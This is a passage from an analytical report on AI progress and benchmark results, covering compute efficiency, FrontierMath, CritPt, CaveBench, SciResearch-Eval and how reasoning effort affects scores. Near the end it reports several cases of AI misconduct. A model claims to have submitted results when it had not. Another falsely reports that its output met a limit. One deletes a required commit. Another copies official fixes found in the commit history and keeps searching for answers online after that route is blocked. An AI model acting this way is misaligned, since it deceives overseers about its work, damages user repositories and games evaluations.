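The paper's estimate of about threefold algorithmic progress per year comes from the last column. It depends heavily on restricting the data to the frontier, so it describes the best releases rather than typical ones. Including all 72 open-weight data points for GPQA Diamond lowers the yearly factor from 4.6 to 1.2, and adjusting for hardware lowers it further to 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers optimise for other things, such as speed or other skills. That is reasonable, and the frontier is what matters to a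 customer looking for the cheapest adequate model.

The price of reaching a given score also falls faster for higher scores. It fell 31-fold per year among the models with the best GPQA Diamond results and 1.7-fold among those with the worst. But the cost of running a whole benchmark on a typical new model stayed flat or rose, because new models were larger and reasoned for longer. A person who always buys the best model may therefore not save money, even though matching last year's score has become cheaper.

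*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) accepts the threefold figure but attributes most of it to the distillation of large models into small ones. On this account, a given score costs less with newer generations largely because small models improve along with the large ones they are distilled from, and so reach scores that used to require a bigger model. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the price of equally useful work has probably fallen more slowly than the price of an equal score.

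### When size changes with the generation

Developers rarely disclose the size of commercial models, which limits every comparison above. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model the same number of tokens, but that is the same amount of computation only if the models have equally many active parameters. If Opus 4.6 activated twice as many parameters as Opus 4, it would have had twice the computation at the same token budget (C = 2 × N × T), and some of its additional reach would come from its size. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule this out. DeepSeek, which publishes its model sizes, nearly doubled the total size of its Flash model between V4 and V4.1.

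Newer models can also be smaller. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT generation, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, by putting more reinforcement learning and other post-training into a smaller model. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

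Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The estimate of a tenfold reduction in pretraining is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

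Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply this post-training to GPT-4.5. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable training problems, which take time to build. Rivals were also catching up with OpenAI, and Anthropic's models were ahead in coding.

The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 was not necessarily cheaper to develop. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, it is debatable whether some of that model's compute belongs in the total.

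GPT-5 shows that a newer model's better score isn't evidence that the model is larger. Its method may not need less computation overall, though, because a reasoning model writes more for each answer.

Epoch AI expected the usual pattern to return with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned to do this kind of post-training at a larger scale. Its *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not publish training compute, so outsiders can't say how much of the four-point difference came from a larger training run.

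### Whether longer reasoning counts as algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress often measure training compute instead of price. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, gives the highest prominent estimate. It suggests that a year after one developer reaches some level of ability, another might need only one-sixtieth of the training compute to reach it.

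MIRI chooses a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. Repeating this for different scores gives a set of slopes. Their weighted average is 1.76 factors of ten per year, which means the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year, or halves every two months. The median slope gives 16-fold a year. After considering other evidence too, MIRI estimates 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

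Each line rests on only a few models, so the slopes vary enormously. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points to one that implies 30,000-fold progress per year. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, over a year. It is more likely that xAI used a lot of compute for the result it got. Ho guesses that progress is 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, so the two overall estimates are closer than the headline suggests.

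A more basic problem is that MIRI's calculation includes the compute used in training but not the compute used to answer, and takes reasoning models at their highest effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's HLE score, for example, rises from 8.1% without reasoning to 34.8% at Max, with no change in training compute. On a chart of training compute against the best score, the whole difference looks like more efficient training. Recent models are more likely to reason at length than those from 2023, so the trend partly reflects a shift of compute from training to answering.

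There is still a good case for counting it. Researchers had to discover how to train models to reason productively, and Ho lists the first reasoning models as an example of software progress, alongside the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The price of an answer may also matter little for some questions about risk, because a few more dollars of computation are unlikely to stop someone who can use a model to help carry out an attack.

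The argument against using training compute as the measure is that it was useful only while training made up most of the cost of an ability. With long reasoning, a developer can pay less for training while users pay more for each answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts reasoning among the important changes that can't be expressed as a gain in efficiency. Excluding reasoning and better data, it estimates that post-Transformer improvements to the core training method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

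Much of the gap between the 30% and 60-fold estimates therefore comes from what each one includes. Someone who wants to know how soon a rival could train a model as good as today's best should count reasoning. The MIRI approach is a reasonable but noisy way to do so, though a rival who relies on distillation first needs access to the larger model. The estimate from Gundlach and colleagues is more relevant to someone who pays for answers, because it includes the tokens.

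These measures diverge widely in the example MIRI uses to check its trend. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 11 times as much training compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later and scored higher. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. By the formula 2 × N × T, its answers still took 3.4 times less computation, because it activates only about 3 billion parameters and the older model activates 72 billion. Running the tests nevertheless cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, because providers charged similar prices per token for both.

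## How configurations rank on mathematics and physics benchmarks

Newer models outrank older ones in both mathematics and physics, often by a wide margin. Within one family and generation, larger models also tend to outrank smaller ones, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to a quarter of the total score. Effort has the least consistent effect of the three. In the physics experiments below, raising it increased one model's score from 62% to 97%, made no measurable difference to several others, and halved another's.

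### FrontierMath by size and generation

The launch results that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 put three sizes of one generation beside earlier and rival models on the corrected version of FrontierMath. Two of the 43 Tier 4 problems are public, and nearly all the Tier 4 scores fit whole numbers of the 41 private ones. The last column uses this to count the problems each model failed to solve:

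| Model | Tiers 1–3 (%) | Tier 4 (%) | Tier 4 problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.0 | 83.0 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.3 | 72.5 | 11 (of 40) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.9 | 68.3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 58.5 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.0 | 56.1 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59.6 | – | – |

Epoch AI's own tests gave results similar to OpenAI's where the two sets overlap. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch's scores as 87% and 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, the last of which is one or two problems more than OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so comparisons among OpenAI's models are more reliable than comparisons between its models and competitors'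 models.

Among the three sizes of GPT-5.6, Terra solves four more Tier 4 problems than Luna, and Sol solves six more than Terra. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest to isolating the effect of generation, because each was OpenAI's flagship when it came out, though OpenAI has not published either model's size. Sol solves about four more Tier 4 problems than GPT-5.5.

The four-problem gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol is too small to establish which model is better. Even if Sol solved every problem that GPT-5.5 did and four more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight between equally good models. The ten-problem gap between Luna and Sol is much stronger evidence of a real difference. Even if Luna solved two problems that Sol missed, and Sol solved twelve that Luna missed, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 80.

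Scores differ more between generations of other developers' models. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while Opus 4.8 reached 56.1% by July. The older score may come from the first version of the test, which contained many errors, but those errors can't explain the whole gap. A score below 10% on that version's 48 private problems means at most four correct answers. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems for the second version. Even if Opus 4.5 had also solved all 12, it would have solved 16 of 41 problems, or 39%.

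Google's models show a similar jump on the old version of Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10% and the preview of Gemini 3 Pro at 38%. The older model lost 21 of the 290 problems to connection errors, and Epoch AI marked them as wrong. With all 21 correct, it would have scored 17%, still less than half of its successor's score. The older run may also have had a smaller token budget, because Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 and reran only some recent models. Trends on the old leaderboard therefore partly reflect the budget change.

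### A small new model against an older flagship

OpenAI described Terra, its middle size, as competitive with GPT-5.5. Their scores differ by one problem out of 285 on Tiers 1–3, and Terra is slightly behind on Tier 4. So within OpenAI's family, moving up one generation and down one size leaves the score roughly unchanged.

Luna, the smallest of the three, matches or beats older flagships from other companies. It scores 19 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Tiers 1–3, and on Tier 4 it solves one more problem than Claude Opus 4.8, which is effectively a tie. It doesn't beat GPT-5.5. Its lead over Gemini may partly reflect differences between OpenAI and Google other than model generation, so Terra's near-tie with GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a smaller model catching up with a flagship.

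The effect of effort is harder to judge from FrontierMath scores. The Decoder notes that Epoch AI ran its models at maximum effort, and OpenAI's scores probably come from the same setting, so the results don't show how much worse the models would do at lower effort. The token comparison in the previous section provides some evidence. GPT-5.2 at low effort matched o4-mini at high effort, so a newer generation (and perhaps a larger model) made up for a much lower setting.

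Epoch AI's list of corrections suggests that a higher effort setting does not always do better on a given problem. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a mistake in one Tier 4 problem, fixed the wording, and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected problem. GPT-5.2 at xhigh, one level up, was presumably rerun too but did not solve it. On a second problem, where the grading program was at fault, GPT-5.2 had the right answer at medium, high and xhigh. With about 40 problems in a tier, a single problem changes a score by more than two points.

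### How near the ceiling the leaders are

By July 2026 the best models had solved nearly 90% of the problems in FrontierMath. Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 Tier 4 problems, and Sol solved about 254 of the 285 on the lower tiers. The highest achievable score may be below 100%, because a few faulty problems could remain even after Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 others in June.

For the same reason, the table can't show which model is best. Fable 5 leads by two problems on Tier 4, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 2 points on Tiers 1–3. A new flagship that solved every remaining Tier 4 problem would gain only 12 points on that tier, about as much as Sol gained over GPT-5.5. A small gain at the top of this test is therefore poor evidence that progress has slowed.

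### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems on a fixed budget

To address the ceiling, Epoch AI created *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were all still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them for difficulty and interest. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

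Each conjecture is a statement in the proof language Lean, and a model succeeds by proving either the statement or its negation. A separate program that the model can't access checks that the submitted proof is valid and that it proves exactly the original statement. Scoring therefore doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, and a model can't get credit for a lucky guess.

A model gets one attempt per conjecture. It works in a sealed container with Lean, a computer algebra system, Python and the source files of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It can hand work to subagents and keep notes. The attempt ends when the model finds a valid proof, spends $300 at list prices or has worked for 72 hours.

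The trade-off between model size and reasoning depends on whether the budget is in dollars or tokens. At late-2026 prices, $300 buys 15 million output tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol or 250 million from GPT-5.6 Luna, before paying for input. A cheap model can therefore try many more ideas for the same money, as the exchange rate between size and tokens would suggest. But Luna would have to write almost 1,000 tokens per second to spend the whole $300 in three days, so it would run out of time first unless it ran many subagents at once.

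*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI systems, and the first results were very low. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 conjectures (3%). Scores this low can't rank configurations, because a model that solved none might have solved two in another run.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the conjectures had been solved. That count covers solutions by anyone, including Epoch AI's attempts with larger budgets and OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs, which settled many of the conjectures at once. It isn't comparable to the two solutions in Epoch AI's first tests, because it depends on unlimited budgets, repeated attempts, and probably models that Epoch AI could not test.

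The solved conjectures may now enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to drop any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. This would treat every model in the comparison the same way, but it would also shrink the test and tend to leave the hardest conjectures.

### Why the order is clearest within a family

Models from different developers have different strengths, so a ranking across companies depends on the subject. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and with versions that use only mathematics or only software engineering tests. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026), Epoch AI found that Claude models generally scored lower on the mathematics index, and higher on the software engineering index, than their overall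 level predicted.

The software advantage has lasted through most generations. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall level. Fable 5's lead on Tier 4 a few weeks later fits that trend.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile, scoring higher in mathematics than in software. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports September 2026 scores of 170 in mathematics, 164 in software and 166 overall for Astra, and 167 in software and 164 overall for Claude Fable 5.1. These indices measure each model relative to others, so a lower mathematics score doesn't mean that mathematics is harder than programming for a Claude model in absolute terms.

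When a Claude model scores lower than a GPT model on FrontierMath, some of the gap may reflect different emphases at Anthropic and OpenAI rather than size, generation or effort. Comparing two models from the same family avoids most of this problem, because both tend to share the strengths and weaknesses of their developer's recipe.

### CritPt: a year of releases against the last steps of effort

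CritPt is the closest physics equivalent to FrontierMath. Its answers are arrays of numbers, formulas or short programs, so guessing is nearly useless. According to Epoch AI, each challenge had more than 40 hours of expert review on average. When the benchmark came out in autumn 2025, its creators reported a score of 5.7% for GPT-5 at high effort. That November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on the public leaderboard, 9.1%.

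A year later, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* has Claude Fable 5.2 in the top three places, at three effort levels:

| Configuration | Score (%) | Correct answers out of 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, November 2025 | 9.1 | 32 |
| Fable 5.2, high | 32.9 | 115 |
| Fable 5.2, xhigh | 35.7 | 125 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 35.4 | 124 |

The last column assumes five runs of 70 problems each, which is Artificial Analysis' usual practice for CritPt and fits every score in the table exactly.

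Raising effort from high to xhigh gains ten correct answers out of 350, or 2.8 points, and raising it from xhigh to max loses one. Each score comes from five runs and has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance. These results therefore show no detectable benefit from paying for the max setting on this kind of problem.

The rise from 9.1% to 35.7% would probably hold on another 70 problems of the same sort. With so few problems, the standard errors are about 3.4 and 5.7 points, or 6.7 for the difference, and the gain of 26.6 points is about four times that. Even at high effort, Fable 5.2 gets more than three times as many answers right as the previous year's best model.

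That comparison changes the developer as well as the year, so it measures how much the best available model improved rather than the effect of one release in one family. It also doesn't cover the lower effort settings. Fable 5.2 might score much worse at low effort than at high, as other models do on the tests below. The CritPt scores do rule out a large gain from the final settings, which add the most tokens.

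The leading models are still far from a perfect score on CritPt. Fable 5.2 fails about two thirds of the time, while the best models on FrontierMath Tier 4 had been failing on an eighth of the problems since the summer. The two percentages don't measure difficulty on a common scale, but they leave CritPt with room to separate future models and FrontierMath Tier 4 with little.

#### The second version has different tools

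CritPt v2 has revised problems, and Artificial Analysis lets models run code in a sandbox. On the original version, models work without tools or an agent harness. Because both the questions and the configuration differ, comparing v1 and v2 scores can't show how much each change contributed.

Access to coding tools can raise scores substantially on its own. The CritPt paper reports that GPT-5 scored around 10% with coding tools, almost double its score without them. That gain of about 4 points is larger than Fable 5.2's gain between high and max effort. Comparing a newer model's v2 score with Gemini 3 Pro's 9.1% would therefore attribute any effect of the sandbox to the model. Artificial Analysis lists the two versions on separate pages, and its overall index uses a harder subset of v2, so "CritPt score" can now refer to at least three different numbers.

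### CaveBench: effort helps one model and hurts another

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a visual test from Tsinghua University, gives fuller evidence on how model generations compare in physics. It simulates 20 pieces of apparatus from mechanics, heat, electromagnetism, sound and optics. In each episode, the simulator operates controls outside the apparatus in six steps. The model receives a description of the apparatus and pictures of its interior at the start and after each step, and has to work out which controls caused the changes.

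The task is hard because effects last beyond the step that caused them. If a pendulum is still tilted in the fourth picture, the model has to infer whether something pushed it again or the tilt is left over from the third step. An answer counts only if every control is right at every step.

Lin and colleagues tested 27 configurations on 200 of these six-step questions. GPT-6.1 Sol got 68.0% and GPT-6.1 Terra 65.0%. The next best, GPT-6 Luna, got 28.5%. The researchers treat that gap as a sign of progress between generations, but Luna is also the small model of its family, so size may explain much of it.

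Several pairs in the results share a name and differ by one or more releases, which makes them a better guide:

| Older model | Score (%) | Newer model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5 | GPT-6 Luna | 28.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.0 | Kimi K2.6 | 3.5 |

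The newer model scored higher in all five comparisons. The gains for Gemini and Kimi are small enough to be chance on 200 questions, and DeepSeek's Flash model also got larger between the two releases. Still, the direction is the same as on FrontierMath. The name "Flash" usually marks a cheaper line, but in two further cases a newer Flash model scored higher than an older model without that name. Qwen3.8 Flash got 14.0% against 11.5% for Qwen3.7 Plus, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash got 12.5% against 5.0% for MiniMax M3.

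The score gaps between model sizes within a generation are smaller here than on FrontierMath Tier 4. Sol beats Terra by only six questions, and Terra leads in three of the five fields. Sol's advantage comes from optics and especially electromagnetism, where it scores 57.5% to Terra's 37.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beats the smaller Haiku 5.5 by 3 points. Neither overall gap is statistically clear.

(Training on the task can outweigh all of this. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 9,000 CaveBench episodes and then on preferred and rejected answers. Its score rose from 0.5% to 31.8%, above GPT-6 Luna's.)

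In a separate experiment, two of the models answered the same 200 questions at low and high effort. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, a gain of 29 questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, a loss of 15. Sol's gain is about three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Gemini's loss is a little over two standard errors.

There are reasons to be careful with the Gemini result. Gemini scored 21.5% in the main comparison, higher than at either setting in the effort experiment, so some other difference between the runs changed its score by at least as much as many of the gaps between models. The researchers also used the same initial output limit at both effort levels and sent a follow-up request for an answer when needed. Longer reasoning is more likely to hit a fixed limit, which may explain part of the drop. They suggest that more reasoning brings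 in more details of the images, including some that the model misreads.

Results for single apparatuses are weaker evidence than they look because each is based on only ten episodes. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on a test of stressed transparent material under polarised light, but that fall is a difference of only two episodes.

Sol's gain from higher effort is substantial compared with the differences between models, but it doesn't change the order at the top of the table. Even at low effort, Sol scores 31 points higher than GPT-6 Luna does in the main comparison.

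### SciResearch-Eval: when the simulator is wrong

CaveBench compares only two effort levels in two models. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) varies effort in eight models on a single laboratory problem. An agent has to measure how a plate of unknown material conducts heat, stores it and loses it to the air. It starts with data from one heating experiment, can design four more, and fits the results with a supplied simulator.

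In many of the tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample or a change in conductivity as the sample warms up. The simulator can still fit the data closely but return the wrong properties. In one such task, the best fit looked nearly perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low. A good experimenter would notice the pattern in the small remaining errors, or heat the plate so gently that the missing effect hardly matters.

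For each property, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The "real" sample is itself a more detailed simulation, so the researchers know the truth exactly. They score a range, on a logarithmic scale, as

interval score = width + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. The formula penalizes a narrow range that misses the true value far more than a wide range that contains it. Weston and colleagues also report coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the ranges, which should be about 95% for a well-calibrated model.

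These are results for the 38 tasks with missing physics. The third column compares the interval score with the same model's default, and tokens are the median output per task:

| Model and effort | Coverage (%) | Interval score against default | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94 | – | 3,300 | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 100 | 2.1× better | 19,200 | $3.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 80 | 12× worse | 2,800 | $0.24 |
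| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 85 | 5.5× worse | 4,100 | $0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99 | – | 20,800 | $1.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 98 | 1.4× worse | 98,300 | $5.55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62 | – | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 76 | 2.9× better | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 97 | 28× better | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 93 | 23× better | 75,700 | $2.96 |
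| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 56 | – | 2,700 | $0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, max | 89 | 7.7× better | 86,100 | $1.61 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 49 | – | 7,400 | $0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 90 | 11× better | 95,800 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, default | 39 | – | 8,200 | $0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 45 | no clear change | 12,200 | $0.39 |

Effort matters more here than in any other result in this section. As effort increases, Opus 5.5 goes from being wrong about a third of the properties it reports as known to being almost always right. Most of the improvement comes between high and xhigh, where token use also grows ninefold. The step from default (medium for Opus) to high adds fewer than 2,000 tokens and raises coverage by 14 points.

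The gain from higher effort depends on the model's generation. All three Claude 5.5 models improve greatly at high effort, but the older Sonnet 4.5 hardly changes. Two open models also do no better at higher settings. Gemma 4 31B stays at about 21% with ten times as many tokens, and Muse Glimmer 30B stays under 20%. Qwen3.8-27B already writes about 70,000 tokens per task at its default setting, nearly as many as Opus at max, and its coverage is 38%. The evidence on Sonnet 4.5 and Muse is weaker than the evidence on Gemma and Qwen, because at higher settings Sonnet 4.5 wrote only 1.5 times as many tokens and Muse only 1.3 times as many.

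Size has a modest effect within the Claude 5.5 generation. At their default effort settings, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku cover 62%, 56% and 49%, and paired tests show no significant difference between Opus and Sonnet. Raising effort can reverse that order. Haiku at max covers 90%, far more than Opus at its default, and costs 9 cents per task against 14. At the top settings, Opus leads again on interval score (lower is better), with 0.028 at xhigh against 0.12 for Haiku, because its ranges are both more accurate and more often right.

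Models differ at least as strikingly at similar token counts. At their default settings, Astra and Opus both use about 3,500 tokens or fewer, but Astra covers 94% of the true values and Opus covers 62%. Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model at default settings, but it writes six times as many tokens as Astra. When its effort is lowered to bring it to about 3,000 tokens, it falls behind Astra, which ranks first at that length.

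#### What the extra reasoning changed

Weston and colleagues used the logs to find out what Opus did differently at max effort. It named the missing physics in 93% of runs, up from 35% at its default effort. It mostly ran the same sort of experiments as it did at its default, then worked out which of its data to trust and how far. Astra experimented differently. Even at its default, it used gentle heating, which produces data that the faulty simulator can explain, in 70% of runs, compared with only 18% for Opus at max.

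Describing Astra's strategy in the prompt helped the Claude 5.5 models much less than raising their effort. At default effort, the prompt improved their interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, whereas raising effort to max improved them by a factor of 7.7 to 23. The prompt increased coverage by at most 7 points. The models' estimates moved closer to the true values, but their ranges also narrowed and kept missing those values. A prompt that only asked for wider ranges had no effect.

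#### The apparent decline at max

Opus and Fable both look slightly worse at their highest setting, and the test's limits are a likely cause for both. Each run could use up to 600,000 input tokens, and the whole conversation counted again at every turn, including earlier reasoning. Of Opus's 198 runs at max across all tasks, 33 hit the limit and ended without a submission. In 16 of those, the model wrote that it had submitted its results when it had not.

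Rerunning the 33 runs with twice the budget produced 22 submissions, raised coverage on the missing-physics tasks from 93% to 99%, and eliminated the difference from xhigh. Fable hit the same limit in 60 of its 66 runs at max. It did submit in its final turn, but nobody has repeated those runs with a larger budget, so it isn't clear whether max effort itself worsens Fable's results or the budget is just too small for it.

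These results all come from one kind of measurement, and most of the non-default settings had a single run per task. The researchers chose to examine runs in depth so that they could trace each failure to its cause. They preregistered the main comparison for Opus, which showed a 23-fold improvement (95% interval 16 to 33), too large for sampling error to explain. The costs are less likely than the scores to carry over to other services, because about 80% of Astra's bill came from charges for storing the conversation between turns, which depend heavily on each service's pricing rules.

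## Where more reasoning does not help

Higher effort usually raises a model's average score, but the model can still fail tasks it solved at low effort. Sometimes the average falls too, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash on CaveBench. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares results task by task when only the effort setting changes.

The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and four open models: Inkling, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. At each effort level, every model answered the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond four times. The models also worked as agents, using tools over many steps, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which require fixing a problem in a real code base. The budget allowed only one run of each agent task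 per effort level. The commercial models ran only up to the xhigh level because max cost too much.

On AIME, more effort helped nearly every model, though the gains shrank as effort increased. Luna scored 25.3% with no reasoning, 75.7% at low effort, 94.7% at high and 96.7% at xhigh. On Terminal-Bench, more effort sometimes lowered scores. Kimi K3 solved 77.5% of the tasks at low, 80.9% at high and 73.0% at max, and Inkling got its best score, 42.7%, with reasoning off.

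### Nested and non-nested sets of solved tasks

Models often fail some tasks at higher effort that they solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it lost eight tasks and gained five, so 13 results changed although the total fell by only three.

Even when a model solves more problems overall at higher effort, it can fail some that it solved at lower effort. Measured by pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is correct, Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low. It solved 21 questions that it had failed at low effort, but failed five that it had solved. On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest.

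A model can solve a task at lower effort and fail it at higher effort even if the extra reasoning did no harm. Suppose it has an 80% chance of solving a task at either effort level. The chance that it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher one is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Over 50 such tasks, moving to the higher level would lose about eight and gain about eight. If the two levels were equally good for Sol, a split at least as uneven as its eight to five would occur more than half the time.

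Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, saying the reversals occurred "at rates comparable to chance". They checked for reversals on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four published runs of each task at each level, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Losses still occurred at every step for all five models they could compare. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 between high and xhigh, falling from 90 tasks to 85. Chance can still produce such losses, since a task with a 30% chance of success per run fails four times in a row about a quarter of the time.

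So a single run at higher effort may fail a task that a lower setting solved. The study doesn't show that higher effort makes any particular task harder.

### The price on tasks that every level solves

The evidence on cost is much stronger. Sun and colleagues compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where more effort could not add successes. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. From low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, the cost rose by a factor of 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

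In agents, effort affects both the number of steps and the reasoning within each one. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol always solved, it made 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, while cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Each call reprocesses the growing transcript, and input accounted for 44% of the cost increase.

For the same reason, turning reasoning off can cost more than using low effort. On one set of tasks that were always solved, Luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with it off.

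Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* similarly describes effort as a setting that affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks and how far it continues before asking the user.

More checking doesn't guarantee a better result. On corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks (described below), all eight models checked their work more at their highest effort level than at their lowest, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. In one Terminal-Bench task, Sol at its highest level reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the test's own check of that limit, while Sol's low-effort run passed the test. In another, GLM-5.2 at max rewrote a repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved change to the code) that the checker required.

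### Looking up the fix

Some of the apparent gain from effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the official fix. The benchmark's containers include each project's commit history, which can contain the commit that fixed the problem. Sol read that commit on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. Sol solved one task both with reasoning off, for $0.19, and at xhigh, for $1.00. With reasoning off, it wrote its own fix. At xhigh, it wrote a fix, found the official one, copied it over its own and confirmed that the files were identical.

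Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, without success. The table shows how many of the 44 tasks each model solved at its lowest and highest reasoning levels, before and after this correction. The lowest level is low for every model except GLM-5.2, whose reasoning settings start at high:

| Model | Original: lowest → highest | Corrected: lowest → highest |
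|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

The average gain from effort falls from about 11 tasks to just under 4, and for Sol it disappears. At the highest effort level, every model does worse after the correction, and the drop is statistically significant for five of the eight.

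The corrected gains are uncertain, because 44 single runs are too few to distinguish a gain of four tasks from no gain. The scoring also counts any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, which can penalize high effort. Still, higher scores at higher effort on the original test aren't good evidence that a model programs better when it reasons for longer.

### Starting low and escalating after a failure

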